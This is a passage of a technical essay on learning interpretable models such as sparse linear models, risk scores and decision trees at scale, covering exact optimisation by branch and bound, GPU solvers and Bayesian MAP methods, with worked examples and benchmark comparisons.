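# Learning interpretable models at scale with optimisation and Bayesian inference

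## What interpretable models are and why large ones are hard to learn

An interpretable model is a machine learning model that a person can follow, part by part, from the input to the prediction. Common kinds are short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, point scores that a doctor can add up by hand, and sums of curves with one curve per input. People use them mostly on tabular data (rows of cases, columns of meaningful measurements) in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, where someone may have to check or contest a decision. Finding the best short tree for a dataset can be a harder computation than training a neural network with a billion parameters, and much of the research on interpretable models at scale is about how to do it.

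### Models, parameters and error

In their review for physicists, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given a set of parameters. Training sets those parameters from data.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example of a decision tree, fitted to simulated data, for deciding whether a bank should grant credit. The tree first rejects customers who already have a loan with the bank, then those with an account balance below 10,354.5. The remaining customers get credit if they are older than 26.5. To learn this tree, an algorithm has to choose an input and a threshold for each of the three branching points (splits) and an answer for each of the four end points (leaves).

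Training error, the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, is a poor guide on its own. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a function that memorises every training example and answers arbitrarily on anything else. It has zero training error but has learned nothing. Practitioners therefore fit candidate models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and use a separate test set only to estimate the chosen model's error. For a fixed number of examples, the gap between training error and error on new data can widen as the class of allowed models gets richer. Keeping models small can therefore reduce this gap, as well as making the models easier for people to understand.

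### Interpretable models, black boxes and post hoc explanations

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. These constraints usually include sparsity, meaning few active parts, for tabular data but usually not for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

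By their definition, a black-box model is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because it is proprietary, which no algorithm can change. Better computation can only help when a model is too complicated, with parts that are too many or too entangled to follow.

A post hoc explanation is an approximate account of a black-box model, made after training. One common method fits a simple model to the black box's predictions. Rudin and colleagues point out that such an explanation must be imperfect, because a perfect one would itself be an interpretable model and could replace the black box. When the explanation looks odd, the user cannot tell whether it or the black box is wrong. Rudin and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS and found that race was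 important in the approximation. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race other than through age and criminal history, which Rudin and colleagues think was a mistake.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more favourable to post hoc explanations, arguing that they can be useful without revealing the mechanism, much as people explain their own decisions without knowing how their brains reached them. That seems right, but a post hoc explanation can still be wrong about the model. With an interpretable model this can't happen because, as Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) put it in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the explanation is an exact representation of the model's logic. The model may still be bad, and Rudin and colleagues stress that being able to read a model can lead people to distrust it.

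### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton separates three meanings of the word. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the prediction in reasonable time. The bank's tree easily meets this standard. A tree with four thousand leaves is harder to classify, because a single prediction may need only a dozen comparisons, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

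Decomposability is a weaker condition that requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a coefficient in a linear model can represent the strength of an association. Lipton warns that such interpretations can be fragile. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

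Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Bottou and colleagues describe a linear text classifier with a vocabulary of 47,152 words. Each weight belongs to one word and the training problem is well understood, but no one could simulate the whole model. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

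Billa and colleagues nevertheless sort methods by type. They list depth-limited decision trees as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods as algorithmically transparent. They apply "algorithmically transparent" to the path from input to prediction, whereas Lipton applies it to training. We therefore learn little from a claim that a method "is interpretable" unless we know which sense is meant and how large the model is.

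### How black-box models became trainable at scale

Training usually means minimising the average loss, a measure of how bad each prediction is, over all the examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one per parameter, and it shows which small changes would reduce the loss. Computing it over millions of examples for every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example at a time:

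w(next) = w − α ∇fᵢ(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, fᵢ for the loss on example i, ∇ for the gradient and α for the step size. The computation needed for each step does not depend on the number of examples.

It does depend on how efficiently a computer can get the gradient. The obvious method is to nudge each parameter in turn and rerun the model, which takes at least one run per parameter. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative, reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which runs the program forwards, records the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. One backward pass gives the slope for every parameter. However many parameters there are, this takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much. In their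 test on a physics formula with 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice the formula's own running time, while nudging took almost 29 times. Reverse mode needs more memory, because the intermediate values have to stay available for the backward pass.

Researchers trained these networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many of the required multiplications in parallel. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition had about 60 million parameters and took a few days to train on a workstation with two GPUs, according to Bottou and colleagues. Researchers later used the same combination of methods and hardware to train networks with billions of parameters. This approach finds a network good enough for prediction but does not find the best possible one, a problem that Bottou and colleagues call intractable.

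Bayesian methods developed in parallel. They start from a prior, which gives probabilities to models before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. Large posteriors rarely have a usable formula, so Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores them by a random walk. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a move from state x to state x′ and accepts it with probability min(1, π(x′)/π(x)), where π is the posterior. Because only the ratio matters, the algorithm doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used refinement, uses the gradient of the log posterior to guide its proposals, so automatic differentiation is useful here too. Variational inference turns the task into optimisation by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior.

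These methods made large probabilistic models practical, though not as fully as gradient descent did for neural networks. *Machine Learning and the Future of Bayesian Computation* (Winter, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports that standard MCMC often fails to converge when a posterior has several distant peaks. Even simple posteriors become difficult with tens or hundreds of millions of observations.

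### Choices that have no gradient

Gradient methods need a small change in a parameter to produce a small, informative change in the objective, and splits do not behave that way. If the balance threshold in the bank's tree rises from 10,354.5 to 10,355, probably no customer in the data changes sides, so the error stays the same and the slope is zero. As the threshold keeps rising, a customer eventually crosses over and the error jumps. The choice of input is even harder for gradient methods, because there is no setting halfway between testing balance and testing age. Including a rule in a list or an input in a linear score is also a yes-or-no choice.

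Approximating the objective partly overcomes the difficulty of learning linear classifiers. Counting errors gives a discontinuous objective, so practitioners usually minimise a smooth loss instead. To limit the number of non-zero coefficients, they often penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 norm) instead of the count itself. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, object to both substitutions because smooth losses make a classifier sensitive to outliers, and the L1 penalty is only guaranteed to find the right sparse solution under conditions that real data rarely meet.

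There are similar workarounds for trees. A "soft" tree sends each case down both branches with some probability, which restores the gradient. However, *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a soft tree no longer makes the hard yes-or-no decisions that made the tree easy to follow. Marton keeps the hard splits and uses a straight-through operator, which makes the hard choice when computing a prediction but treats it as smooth when computing the gradient. This method adjusts all the splits together and produces an ordinary, readable tree. It doesn't prove how far that tree is from the best one, but Marton accepts this, arguing that exact methods are slow and often overfit.

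Most people still use greedy algorithms. The best known, CART (classification and regression trees, from 1984), picks whichever split helps most at each step and never goes back to correct an earlier one. Rudin and colleagues chose one dataset, a standard test problem called Monk 2, to illustrate the drawback. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found one with 9 leaves that classified 73.15% correctly. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, which included 79 classification datasets, greedy trees predicted about as well as GOSDT's, and slightly better if anything. GOSDT's trees were clearly smaller but took roughly 100 times longer to train. On this evidence, exact search is more reliable for making trees smaller than for making them more accurate.

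The extra time is needed because constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-hard, as Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) starts from this result. NP-hardness means that a method that was fast on every instance of this problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and packing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

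The number of possible decision trees grows rapidly with depth. With 20 yes-or-no inputs and complete trees that never test the same input twice on one path, there are 7,220 ways to choose the splits in a tree two levels deep, about 760 million for three levels, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for four.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular datasets can be much easier. Cynthia Rudin makes the case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She concedes that they can pose hard computational problems, but argues that theory and careful systems engineering together can solve them.

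### One objective, read in two ways

Most of the methods in this field minimise some version of the same objective:

average loss on the training data + λ × complexity of the model

Complexity might be the number of leaves, rules or non-zero coefficients. Some requirements, such as a maximum depth, are imposed as hard limits instead. λ sets the weight of complexity relative to the loss. If the loss is the fraction of training examples misclassified, then with 1,000 examples and λ = 0.005, an extra leaf lowers the objective only if it corrects more than five errors. Ustun and Rudin call λ the price of interpretability, meaning the most training accuracy one would give up to make the model one unit simpler.

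The Bayesian route leads to the same kind of problem. Write f for a model and D for the data. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) model is the one with the highest posterior probability, and three lines connect it to the objective above:

P(f | D) = P(D | f) × P(f) / P(D)

−log P(f | D) = −log P(D | f) − log P(f) + log P(D)

MAP model = the f that minimises −log P(D | f) − log P(f)

We can drop the last term of the second line because it is the same for every model. This leaves a loss, −log P(D | f), which is large when the model gives the observed outcomes a low probability, and a penalty, −log P(f), which is large when the prior gives the model a low probability. If the prior makes a tree less probable by a constant factor for each extra leaf, the penalty grows by a fixed amount per leaf. But this loss depends on predicted probabilities, so the MAP tree can differ from the tree with the fewest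 training errors.

*MAPTree* (Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun, 2023) uses this equivalence. In its prior, the probability that a node splits falls with its depth d, as α(1 + d)^(−β), where the user sets the constants α and β. The paper then constructs a search problem in which each tree's score is minus the log of the joint probability of the tree and the labels. The tree with the lowest score is therefore the MAP tree, and an optimisation algorithm can look for it.

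A full posterior gives uncertainty over models, while optimisation can certify that a model is optimal. If two trees with different first splits are almost equally probable, we can see this from the posterior but not from the MAP tree alone. To certify a model, the algorithm keeps a lower bound on the objective of any possible model, along with the best model found so far. When that model's objective equals the bound, no model is better. (Branch and bound, the usual technique, uses such bounds to discard whole groups of models without examining each one.) If time runs out first, the remaining gap limits how much better any other model could be. Rudin and colleagues explain that this matters in practice because, when a greedy tree predicts badly, no one knows whether small trees are wrong for the data or the algorithm missed a good one. The certificate covers only the objective on the training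 data, so it does not guarantee low test error.

### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is the size of the search space. Sullivan and colleagues note that the running time of optimal-tree algorithms grows exponentially with depth. In 2023 they wrote that existing algorithms could handle trees up to about five levels deep, on thousands of data points with tens of inputs.

Posteriors over trees are also hard to explore. MCMC tends to get stuck near one group of similar trees. Its mixing time is the number of steps it takes before the samples represent the posterior, and Sullivan and colleagues describe this as often exponentially long in practice.

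The last obstacle is how much a reader can take in. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and faster computers don't raise that limit.

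## Exact optimisation of sparse linear models and risk scores

A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. If most of the weights are zero, a person can easily see which inputs matter and by how much. Finding the best such model requires deciding which inputs to include. For decades most statisticians thought it was impossible to solve this problem exactly with more than about 30 inputs. Solvers can now do it with tens of thousands, and with millions on favourable data.

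### The problem and its size

Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, write the problem like this:

minimise f(Xβ, y) + λ₂‖β‖²

with at most k non-zero coefficients, and |βⱼ| ≤ M for every input j

X is the data table, with n rows of observations and p columns of inputs. y contains the outcomes, and β contains the p coefficients. The loss f is the squared error when the outcome is a quantity, and the logistic loss when it is yes or no. The ridge penalty, λ₂‖β‖², is λ₂ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and it shrinks them all towards zero. M limits the absolute value of each coefficient, and the user has to set it high enough not to exclude the best model.

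Once the k inputs are chosen, fitting their coefficients is quick because the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Choosing the inputs is hard. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 inputs from 1,000, and a computer that fitted a billion subsets a second would need more than eight million years to try them all. Bayesian variable selection spreads probability over the same subsets instead of picking one, so it has just as many to consider.

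To hand the choice to a solver, we give each input an indicator zⱼ that is either 0 or 1, and write the limits as

|βⱼ| ≤ M zⱼ for every j, and z₁ + z₂ + … + zₚ ≤ k

The coefficient must be zero when zⱼ is 0 and can be up to M in size when zⱼ is 1. A problem with both integer and continuous variables is a mixed-integer program, and commercial solvers for these existed long before anyone used them for statistics.

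### Branch and bound

Branch and bound builds a tree of partial decisions. Each node of the tree fixes some indicators at 0 or 1 and leaves the others open, and the root leaves them all open. At each node the solver does the following:

1. It relaxes the open indicators, letting them take any value between 0 and 1. An input can then be 30% included, which makes no sense as a model but turns the node into a convex problem.
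2. It minimises the relaxed objective. The relaxed problem allows everything the node allows and more, so this minimum is a lower bound on the objective of every real model in the node.
3. It looks for a real model nearby, for example by keeping the inputs with the largest relaxed coefficients and refitting. If this beats the best model so far, it becomes the new best.
4. It compares the lower bound with the best model's objective. If the bound is no lower, nothing in the node can win, and the solver prunes it (discards it along with every subset beneath it).
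5. Otherwise it branches. It picks an open indicator and creates two new nodes, one with that indicator at 0 and one with it at 1.

The lowest bound among the open nodes is a lower bound on the optimal objective of the whole problem. The optimality gap is the difference between this bound and the objective of the best model found so far, and solvers usually report it as a percentage of that model's objective.

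In the second step, fast solvers minimise the relaxed objective only approximately, and an approximate minimum lies above the true one. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) points out that the approximate minimum is therefore not a valid lower bound, and pruning with it could discard the best model. Every relaxed problem has a dual problem whose values never exceed the relaxed minimum, so the solver computes a dual value from its approximate coefficients and prunes with that instead.

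### The perspective relaxation

The number of nodes the search needs depends mostly on how tight the bounds are. The plain relaxation above is weak because it can include inputs with indicators close to zero. With M = 5, a coefficient of 0.5 needs an indicator of only 0.1, so a limit of one input can allow ten inputs with coefficients of that size.

The perspective relaxation replaces βⱼ² in the ridge penalty with βⱼ²/zⱼ, counting 0/0 as zero. The objective stays the same when every zⱼ is 0 or 1, because a coefficient must be zero when its indicator is zero. Fractional indicators increase the penalty on nonzero coefficients. For example, a coefficient of 0.5 with an indicator of 0.1 contributes 2.5 instead of 0.25. The new relaxed objective is never lower than the old one, so neither is its minimum, and the bound is at least as tight.

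A three-input example can be worked by hand. There are three observations, with outcomes 4, 3 and 3. Input 1 equals 1 for the first observation and 0 for the others, and inputs 2 and 3 do the same for the second and third observations. Each coefficient is therefore the prediction for one observation. The loss is the sum of squared errors, with λ₂ = 1 and M = 5. We set k = 1, so the model can use only one input.

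At the root, the plain relaxation minimises (4 − β₁)² + β₁² + (3 − β₂)² + β₂² + (3 − β₃)² + β₃². The minimum is at β = (2, 1.5, 1.5), which requires indicators of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These sum to 1, so the one-input limit does not change this solution, and the bound is 17.

With the perspective penalty, the best coefficient for a given indicator is yⱼzⱼ/(1 + zⱼ), which leaves a cost of yⱼ²/(1 + zⱼ). We therefore minimise

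16/(1 + z₁) + 9/(1 + z₂) + 9/(1 + z₃), with z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 1

The minimum is at z = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), where the three terms are 10, 7.5 and 7.5, and the bound is 25. The relaxed coefficients are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the largest and refitting gives a real model that uses input 1 with a coefficient of 2. Its objective is 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 26, and this is the best model so far. We then branch on input 1:

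| Node | Plain bound | Perspective bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 17 | 25 |
| Input 1 included | 26 | 26 |
| Input 1 excluded | 25 | 28 |

Including input 1 uses up the budget, so that node contains only the model we already have. Excluding it gives a perspective bound of 28, which is above 26, so we prune the node and the search ends after three nodes. The plain bound for the same node is 25, which doesn't rule out a model better than 26, so the solver has to split again on input 2 and finishes after five nodes. Input 1 is obviously the best choice in this example. With real data the inputs overlap, so the value of one depends on which others are in the model, and a difference like this compounds at every level of the tree.

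Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab (2020), in *Sparse Regression at Scale*, work with a slightly different objective, which charges a price λ₀ for each non-zero coefficient instead of setting a limit k. In that version we can eliminate the indicators. Leaving M aside, the cheapest way to pay for a coefficient β is the minimum of λ₀z + λ₂β²/z over z between 0 and 1, which is

2√(λ₀λ₂) × |β| when |β| ≤ √(λ₀/λ₂)

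λ₀ + λ₂β² when |β| is larger

The relaxed problem is therefore an ordinary regression with a penalty that depends on coefficient size. Small coefficients are penalised in proportion to their absolute value, while large ones incur the full fixed penalty for being included in the model plus the ridge penalty.

The perspective relaxation relies on the ridge penalty, so it helps less when the penalty's weight λ₂ is small. Hazimeh and colleagues prove that when λ₂ is small enough that M ≤ ½√(λ₀/λ₂), the plain relaxation with its cap M gives a bound at least as tight as the perspective relaxation without a cap. Their method combines the perspective relaxation with the cap.

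### From 30 inputs to a million

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) was the first paper to show that general mixed-integer solvers could handle realistic versions of this problem. The standard statistical package of the time, leaps, could handle only about 30 inputs. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved cases with hundreds of inputs and thousands of observations to proven optimality in minutes. With one or two thousand inputs and at most 100 observations, it found very good models in minutes but took hours to prove them optimal.

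They also showed that a good starting point speeds up the solver. On a diabetes dataset with 350 patients and 64 inputs, they ran a quick gradient-based heuristic and gave its solution to Gurobi as a starting point. For models with 20 inputs, the heuristic took a second and ended with an objective about 15% above the best. Gurobi alone had not matched the best model after 500 seconds, but it did so in 77 seconds when it started from the heuristic's solution.

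They argued more broadly that statisticians had dismissed integer programming in the 1970s and 1980s and not reconsidered it since. By their account, solver software became about 580,000 times faster on the same machines between 1991 and 2013, which combines a 29,000-fold speedup across versions of the solver CPLEX with a 20-fold speedup across versions of Gurobi. Hardware became about 320,000 times faster between 1993 and 2013, giving a combined speedup of roughly 200 billion times.

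I would not rely on the last figure. Much of the software measurement comes from the industry that sells these solvers. Robert Bixby, who published the version-by-version tests, co-founded the companies behind both CPLEX and Gurobi. The hardware figure is the peak speed of the world's fastest supercomputers, which branch and bound on an office machine cannot reach. The software gain alone is still enormous, and it is the part that changed what statisticians could do.

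General solvers still struggled at around 10,000 inputs. Hazimeh and colleagues built L0BnB, a solver that exploits the structure of the problem instead of relying on commercial software. It solves each relaxation by coordinate descent, adjusting one coefficient at a time. Because nearly all the coefficients are zero, it works on a small active set and only occasionally checks whether to add another input. It also starts each node from the parent's solution, which is usually almost right. The error in its dual bounds depends on the number of non-zero coefficients in the relaxed solution, not on the total number of inputs.

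On simulated data with 1,000 observations and 10 relevant inputs, L0BnB took 0.7 seconds when there were 1,000 inputs in total, 3 seconds for 10,000, 34 seconds for 100,000 and 1,112 seconds for a million. Gurobi took 70 seconds for 1,000 inputs and still had a 15% optimality gap after four hours for 10,000. Most of L0BnB's speed advantage comes from its special-purpose relaxation solver. When Hazimeh and colleagues replaced that solver with MOSEK, a commercial one, the time for 10,000 inputs rose from 3 seconds to 3,802.

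The L0BnB experiments also included real data on vitamin B2 production in bacteria, with 71 samples and 4,088 genetic measurements, which pairwise combinations expanded to 8,362,004 inputs. At the penalty selected by cross-validation, L0BnB solved every case, up to 15 non-zero coefficients, in under a minute. But with so few samples and so many inputs, many subsets may fit almost equally well, so the optimality certificate does not show that the chosen genes are the right ones.

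These times look better than a user should expect, for two reasons. L0BnB stops at a gap of 1%, so "solved" means proven to be within 1% of optimal. In the simulations, Hazimeh and colleagues also set M and λ₂ using the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. With no cap, the million-input case took about three hours instead of 19 minutes.

### What makes a case hard

The number of inputs is only one influence on the running time, and often a minor one. Hazimeh and colleagues varied the others one at a time:

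| What they varied | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, relative to its best value (1,000,000 inputs) | 10 times: 8 seconds | One tenth: 23% gap after 4 hours |
| Correlation between neighbouring inputs (100,000 inputs) | 0.1: 35 seconds | 0.9: 13% gap after 2 hours |
| Inputs that truly matter (10,000 inputs) | 10: 4 seconds | 20: 10% gap after 2 hours |
| Observations (10,000 inputs) | 1,000: 11 seconds | 100: 42% gap after 2 hours |
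| Signal-to-noise ratio (1,000 inputs) | 5: 0.8 seconds | 0.5: 231 seconds |

All of these make sense in terms of bounds. If two inputs are nearly identical, or the data are too few or too noisy to separate them, many subsets have almost the same objective value. The solver can then prune a node only after it has fixed most of the indicators. A strong ridge penalty tightens the perspective relaxation, so the solver can prune earlier.

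### Moving the search to GPUs

GPUs are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, so they are poorly suited to branch and bound, which processes nodes one after another, each with different indicators fixed. Coordinate descent also updates coefficients one at a time. The standard alternative for solving the relaxations is the interior-point method, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of variables, and it can't make much use of a parent node's solution.

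OKGLM, the solver by Liu and colleagues, runs partly on the GPU. It reformulates each relaxation so that a gradient method can solve it, and nearly all the computation is then multiplying the data matrix by a vector. It still processes one node at a time, and the CPU searches for feasible models and chooses where to branch.

The next step was to process many nodes together, which Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026) did for linear regression in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*. Their algorithm updates every coefficient at once, using a large matrix that the solver computes once and shares across all nodes. Even with one node at a time, the solver took 257 seconds on a problem with 10,000 observations and 100,000 inputs, compared with 1,514 seconds for L0BnB. In a separate test with 100,000 inputs, batches of 100 nodes let it process over 25 times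 as many nodes per second but used 62% more memory.

L0BnB was still faster on easy problems. With 30,000 inputs, of which five mattered, it took 1.4 seconds and the GPU method took 19. But when 15 inputs mattered, L0BnB took 3,017 seconds and the GPU method took 364. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, neither finished within four hours, though the GPU method processed about 100,000 nodes in that time and L0BnB fewer than 2,000.

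Liu and Lodi extended the idea to logistic regression and other losses. In their design, the ordinary processor manages the tree: it keeps the queue of open nodes, prunes, and creates new ones. The GPU takes a batch of nodes and does all the arithmetic for them, including finding real models and choosing where to branch. Two ideas make this possible:

- Nodes in a batch have different numbers of open inputs, which would normally spoil the parallelism. The solver pads the shorter lists with values of minus infinity, so that they all have the same length and a standard GPU routine can sort them together. The padding ends up at the bottom, where the solver ignores it.
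- Liu and Lodi prove that the relaxed indicators follow directly from the relaxed coefficients. In the example above, dividing 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 by their sum gives back 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The inputs with the largest coefficients therefore also have the largest indicators, and the GPU can round and branch on the coefficients without solving anything else.

The largest real dataset tested was DOROTHEA, a drug-discovery dataset with 2,300 compounds and 89,989 inputs describing each molecule. With k = 45, the new solver certified the best logistic model in 2,198 seconds, after 15,873 nodes. OKGLM and Gurobi reached the three-hour limit with optimality gaps of 0.06% and 0.17%, small enough that their models would do for most purposes. With k = 5, OKGLM took 19 seconds and the new solver took 34, because the tree had only 11 nodes and there was little to batch.

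The simulated logistic problems show a much larger difference. All of them had k = 10 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring inputs:

| Inputs | Liu and Lodi: nodes | Liu and Lodi: time | OKGLM after at most 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3,865 | 101 seconds | Solved in 7,790 seconds |
| 4,000 | 26,861 | 80 seconds | Solved in 10,361 seconds |
| 1,000 | 742,719 | 474 seconds | 70% gap |
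| 500 | 3,763,479 | 4,348 seconds | 70% gap |

The smallest problem was by far the hardest. Liu and Lodi set the number of observations equal to the number of inputs, so the 16,000-input case had 16,000 observations and the 500-input case only 500. Subsets are harder to tell apart with less data, and the solver needed almost a thousand times as many nodes for the 500-input case. The table therefore can't show how running time grows with inputs alone, and it would be misleading to summarise it as showing that the method scales to 16,000 inputs.

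OKGLM's gaps on these problems might be smaller if it didn't stop some of its bound calculations early. MOSEK, which doesn't stop early, got to within 7% on the 500-input case. Gurobi and MOSEK ran on eight processor cores, while the new solver ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU. OKGLM is the fairest comparison because it also computes its bounds on a GPU, using the same method as the new solver.

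The next bottleneck is creating and managing nodes on the CPU, which took 3,190 of the 4,348 seconds in the 500-input case. Computing the lower bounds took only 467 seconds, so faster GPUs would now help very little for trees with millions of nodes. The solver can also collect every near-optimal subset, instead of only the best, if it prunes less aggressively.

### Does the best subset predict best?

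Computing a certificate is only worthwhile if the objective is the right one. The main alternative is the lasso, which replaces the limit k with an L1 penalty and so makes the whole problem convex. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest.

Bertsimas and colleagues found in simulations that best subset selection predicted better than the lasso, with fewer inputs. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, objected that the simulations had unrealistically little noise. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from about 2 to 10, so a perfect model could explain between 67% and 91% of the variation in the outcome. In their experience, 50% is rare for noisy observational data, and 20%, a ratio of 0.25, may be more typical.

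They reran the comparison with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. The lasso predicted better on noisy data and best subset on clean data. Best subset overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 0.42 with 500 observations and 100 inputs, and at about 1.22 with 100 observations and 10 inputs. With 1,000 inputs and at most 100 observations, best subset often did worse than the lasso at every ratio tested. Forward stepwise selection, a greedy method that adds one input at a time, did about as well as best subset throughout.

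The exact method was at a disadvantage here, as Hastie and colleagues acknowledge, because they allowed Gurobi only three minutes per model size. In the 1,000-input settings it proved optimality for fewer than 2 of the 50 sizes on average, so some of the subsets it returned may not have been the best. Even with this limit, the solver took about two hours for a full set of sizes, while the lasso took one or two hundredths of a second.

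Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, agree that best subset does badly on noisy data and explain why. If none of the inputs has a real effect, best subset picks the k inputs that fit the noise most closely, which gives the worst predictions of any least-squares model of that size. This happens because best subset searches aggressively for the closest fit and does not shrink the coefficients it selects, whereas the lasso searches less aggressively and shrinks its coefficients.

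Their remedy is to keep the limit k and add a shrinkage penalty, either ridge or lasso. They simulated 40 observations of 60 inputs, five of which mattered. On noisy data, the combined method predicted about as well as the better of ridge regression and the lasso. It used fewer inputs than the lasso, whose best models had between 11 and 20 on average. On clean data, the best amount of shrinkage was close to zero, so the method was almost the same as best subset selection.

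This reply seems right to me, and later work has adopted it. L0BnB and the GPU solvers include this kind of shrinkage through the λ₂‖β‖² term in their objective, so the objection doesn't apply to the problem they solve. The term also tightens the perspective relaxation.

Hastie and colleagues also tested the relaxed lasso, which fits a lasso and then undoes part of the shrinkage. It matched or beat the other methods in nearly every setting, took milliseconds, and was as sparse as best subset except on noisy data. They found that the four methods differed little in the share of variation they explained. The relaxed lasso is a strong choice if only prediction matters. Exact optimisation is easier to justify when inputs are highly correlated, when someone needs proof that no better small model exists, or when the model has to obey further constraints. Bertsimas and colleagues note that their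 formulation accepts additional linear constraints on the coefficients with little change.

### Risk scores

One such constraint is that the coefficients should be small whole numbers, so that a doctor can apply the model without a computer. The result is a risk score. The 2HELPS2B score, which Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues published in 2017, estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Most of its inputs come from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity:

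| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| One of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

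A patient with an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic discharges has 3 points and a risk of 50%. The risk score is a sparse logistic regression, with risk = 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)). It easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability.

Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression, the obvious way to build such a score, can make the model much worse. For example, coefficients of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4 round to 1, 0 and 0, which removes two useful inputs.

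RiskSLIM, the method behind 2HELPS2B, searches over whole numbers directly. Ustun and Rudin describe it in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, from 2019. It minimises the logistic loss plus a price for each non-zero coefficient, with every coefficient a whole number in a range such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss is a curved function, which integer solvers handle poorly, so RiskSLIM approximates it with cutting planes:

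1. Compute the loss and its slope at one set of coefficients. This gives a flat plane that touches the loss there and, because the loss is convex, lies below it everywhere else.
2. Find the whole-number coefficients that minimise the highest of the planes so far, plus the price of the non-zero coefficients. Since the planes never rise above the true loss, this minimum is a lower bound.
3. Compute the true loss at those coefficients, add a new plane there, and repeat until the bound meets the best true objective.

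Only the calculation of the loss and its slope uses the data, so the integer program does not grow with the number of patients. The basic version solves a complete integer program in every round, and each is harder than the last. RiskSLIM avoids this by building a single branch-and-bound tree and adding planes whenever the search reaches a new whole-number solution. It can certify that a score is optimal, but the search can still take a very long time when there are many inputs.

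FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives up the certificate of optimality to run faster. It starts with non-integer coefficients and chooses inputs by beam search. This adds one input at a time, as forward stepwise selection does, but keeps several of the best partial models at each step, so an early mistake is less likely to spoil the final model. It then swaps inputs in and out to get a collection of good models with different inputs.

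FasterRisk turns each model into a score by multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor and then rounding them, and it tries many factors. With a factor of 2.5, the coefficients 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4 become 3.5, 1 and 1, so only the 3.5 still needs rounding. The method rounds the coefficients one at a time, choosing up or down to keep the loss low. The printed risk table accounts for the factor, so the doctor never sees it. The whole process takes minutes and produces a set of scores, so a doctor can choose one whose inputs make medical sense.

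## Finding the best small decision tree

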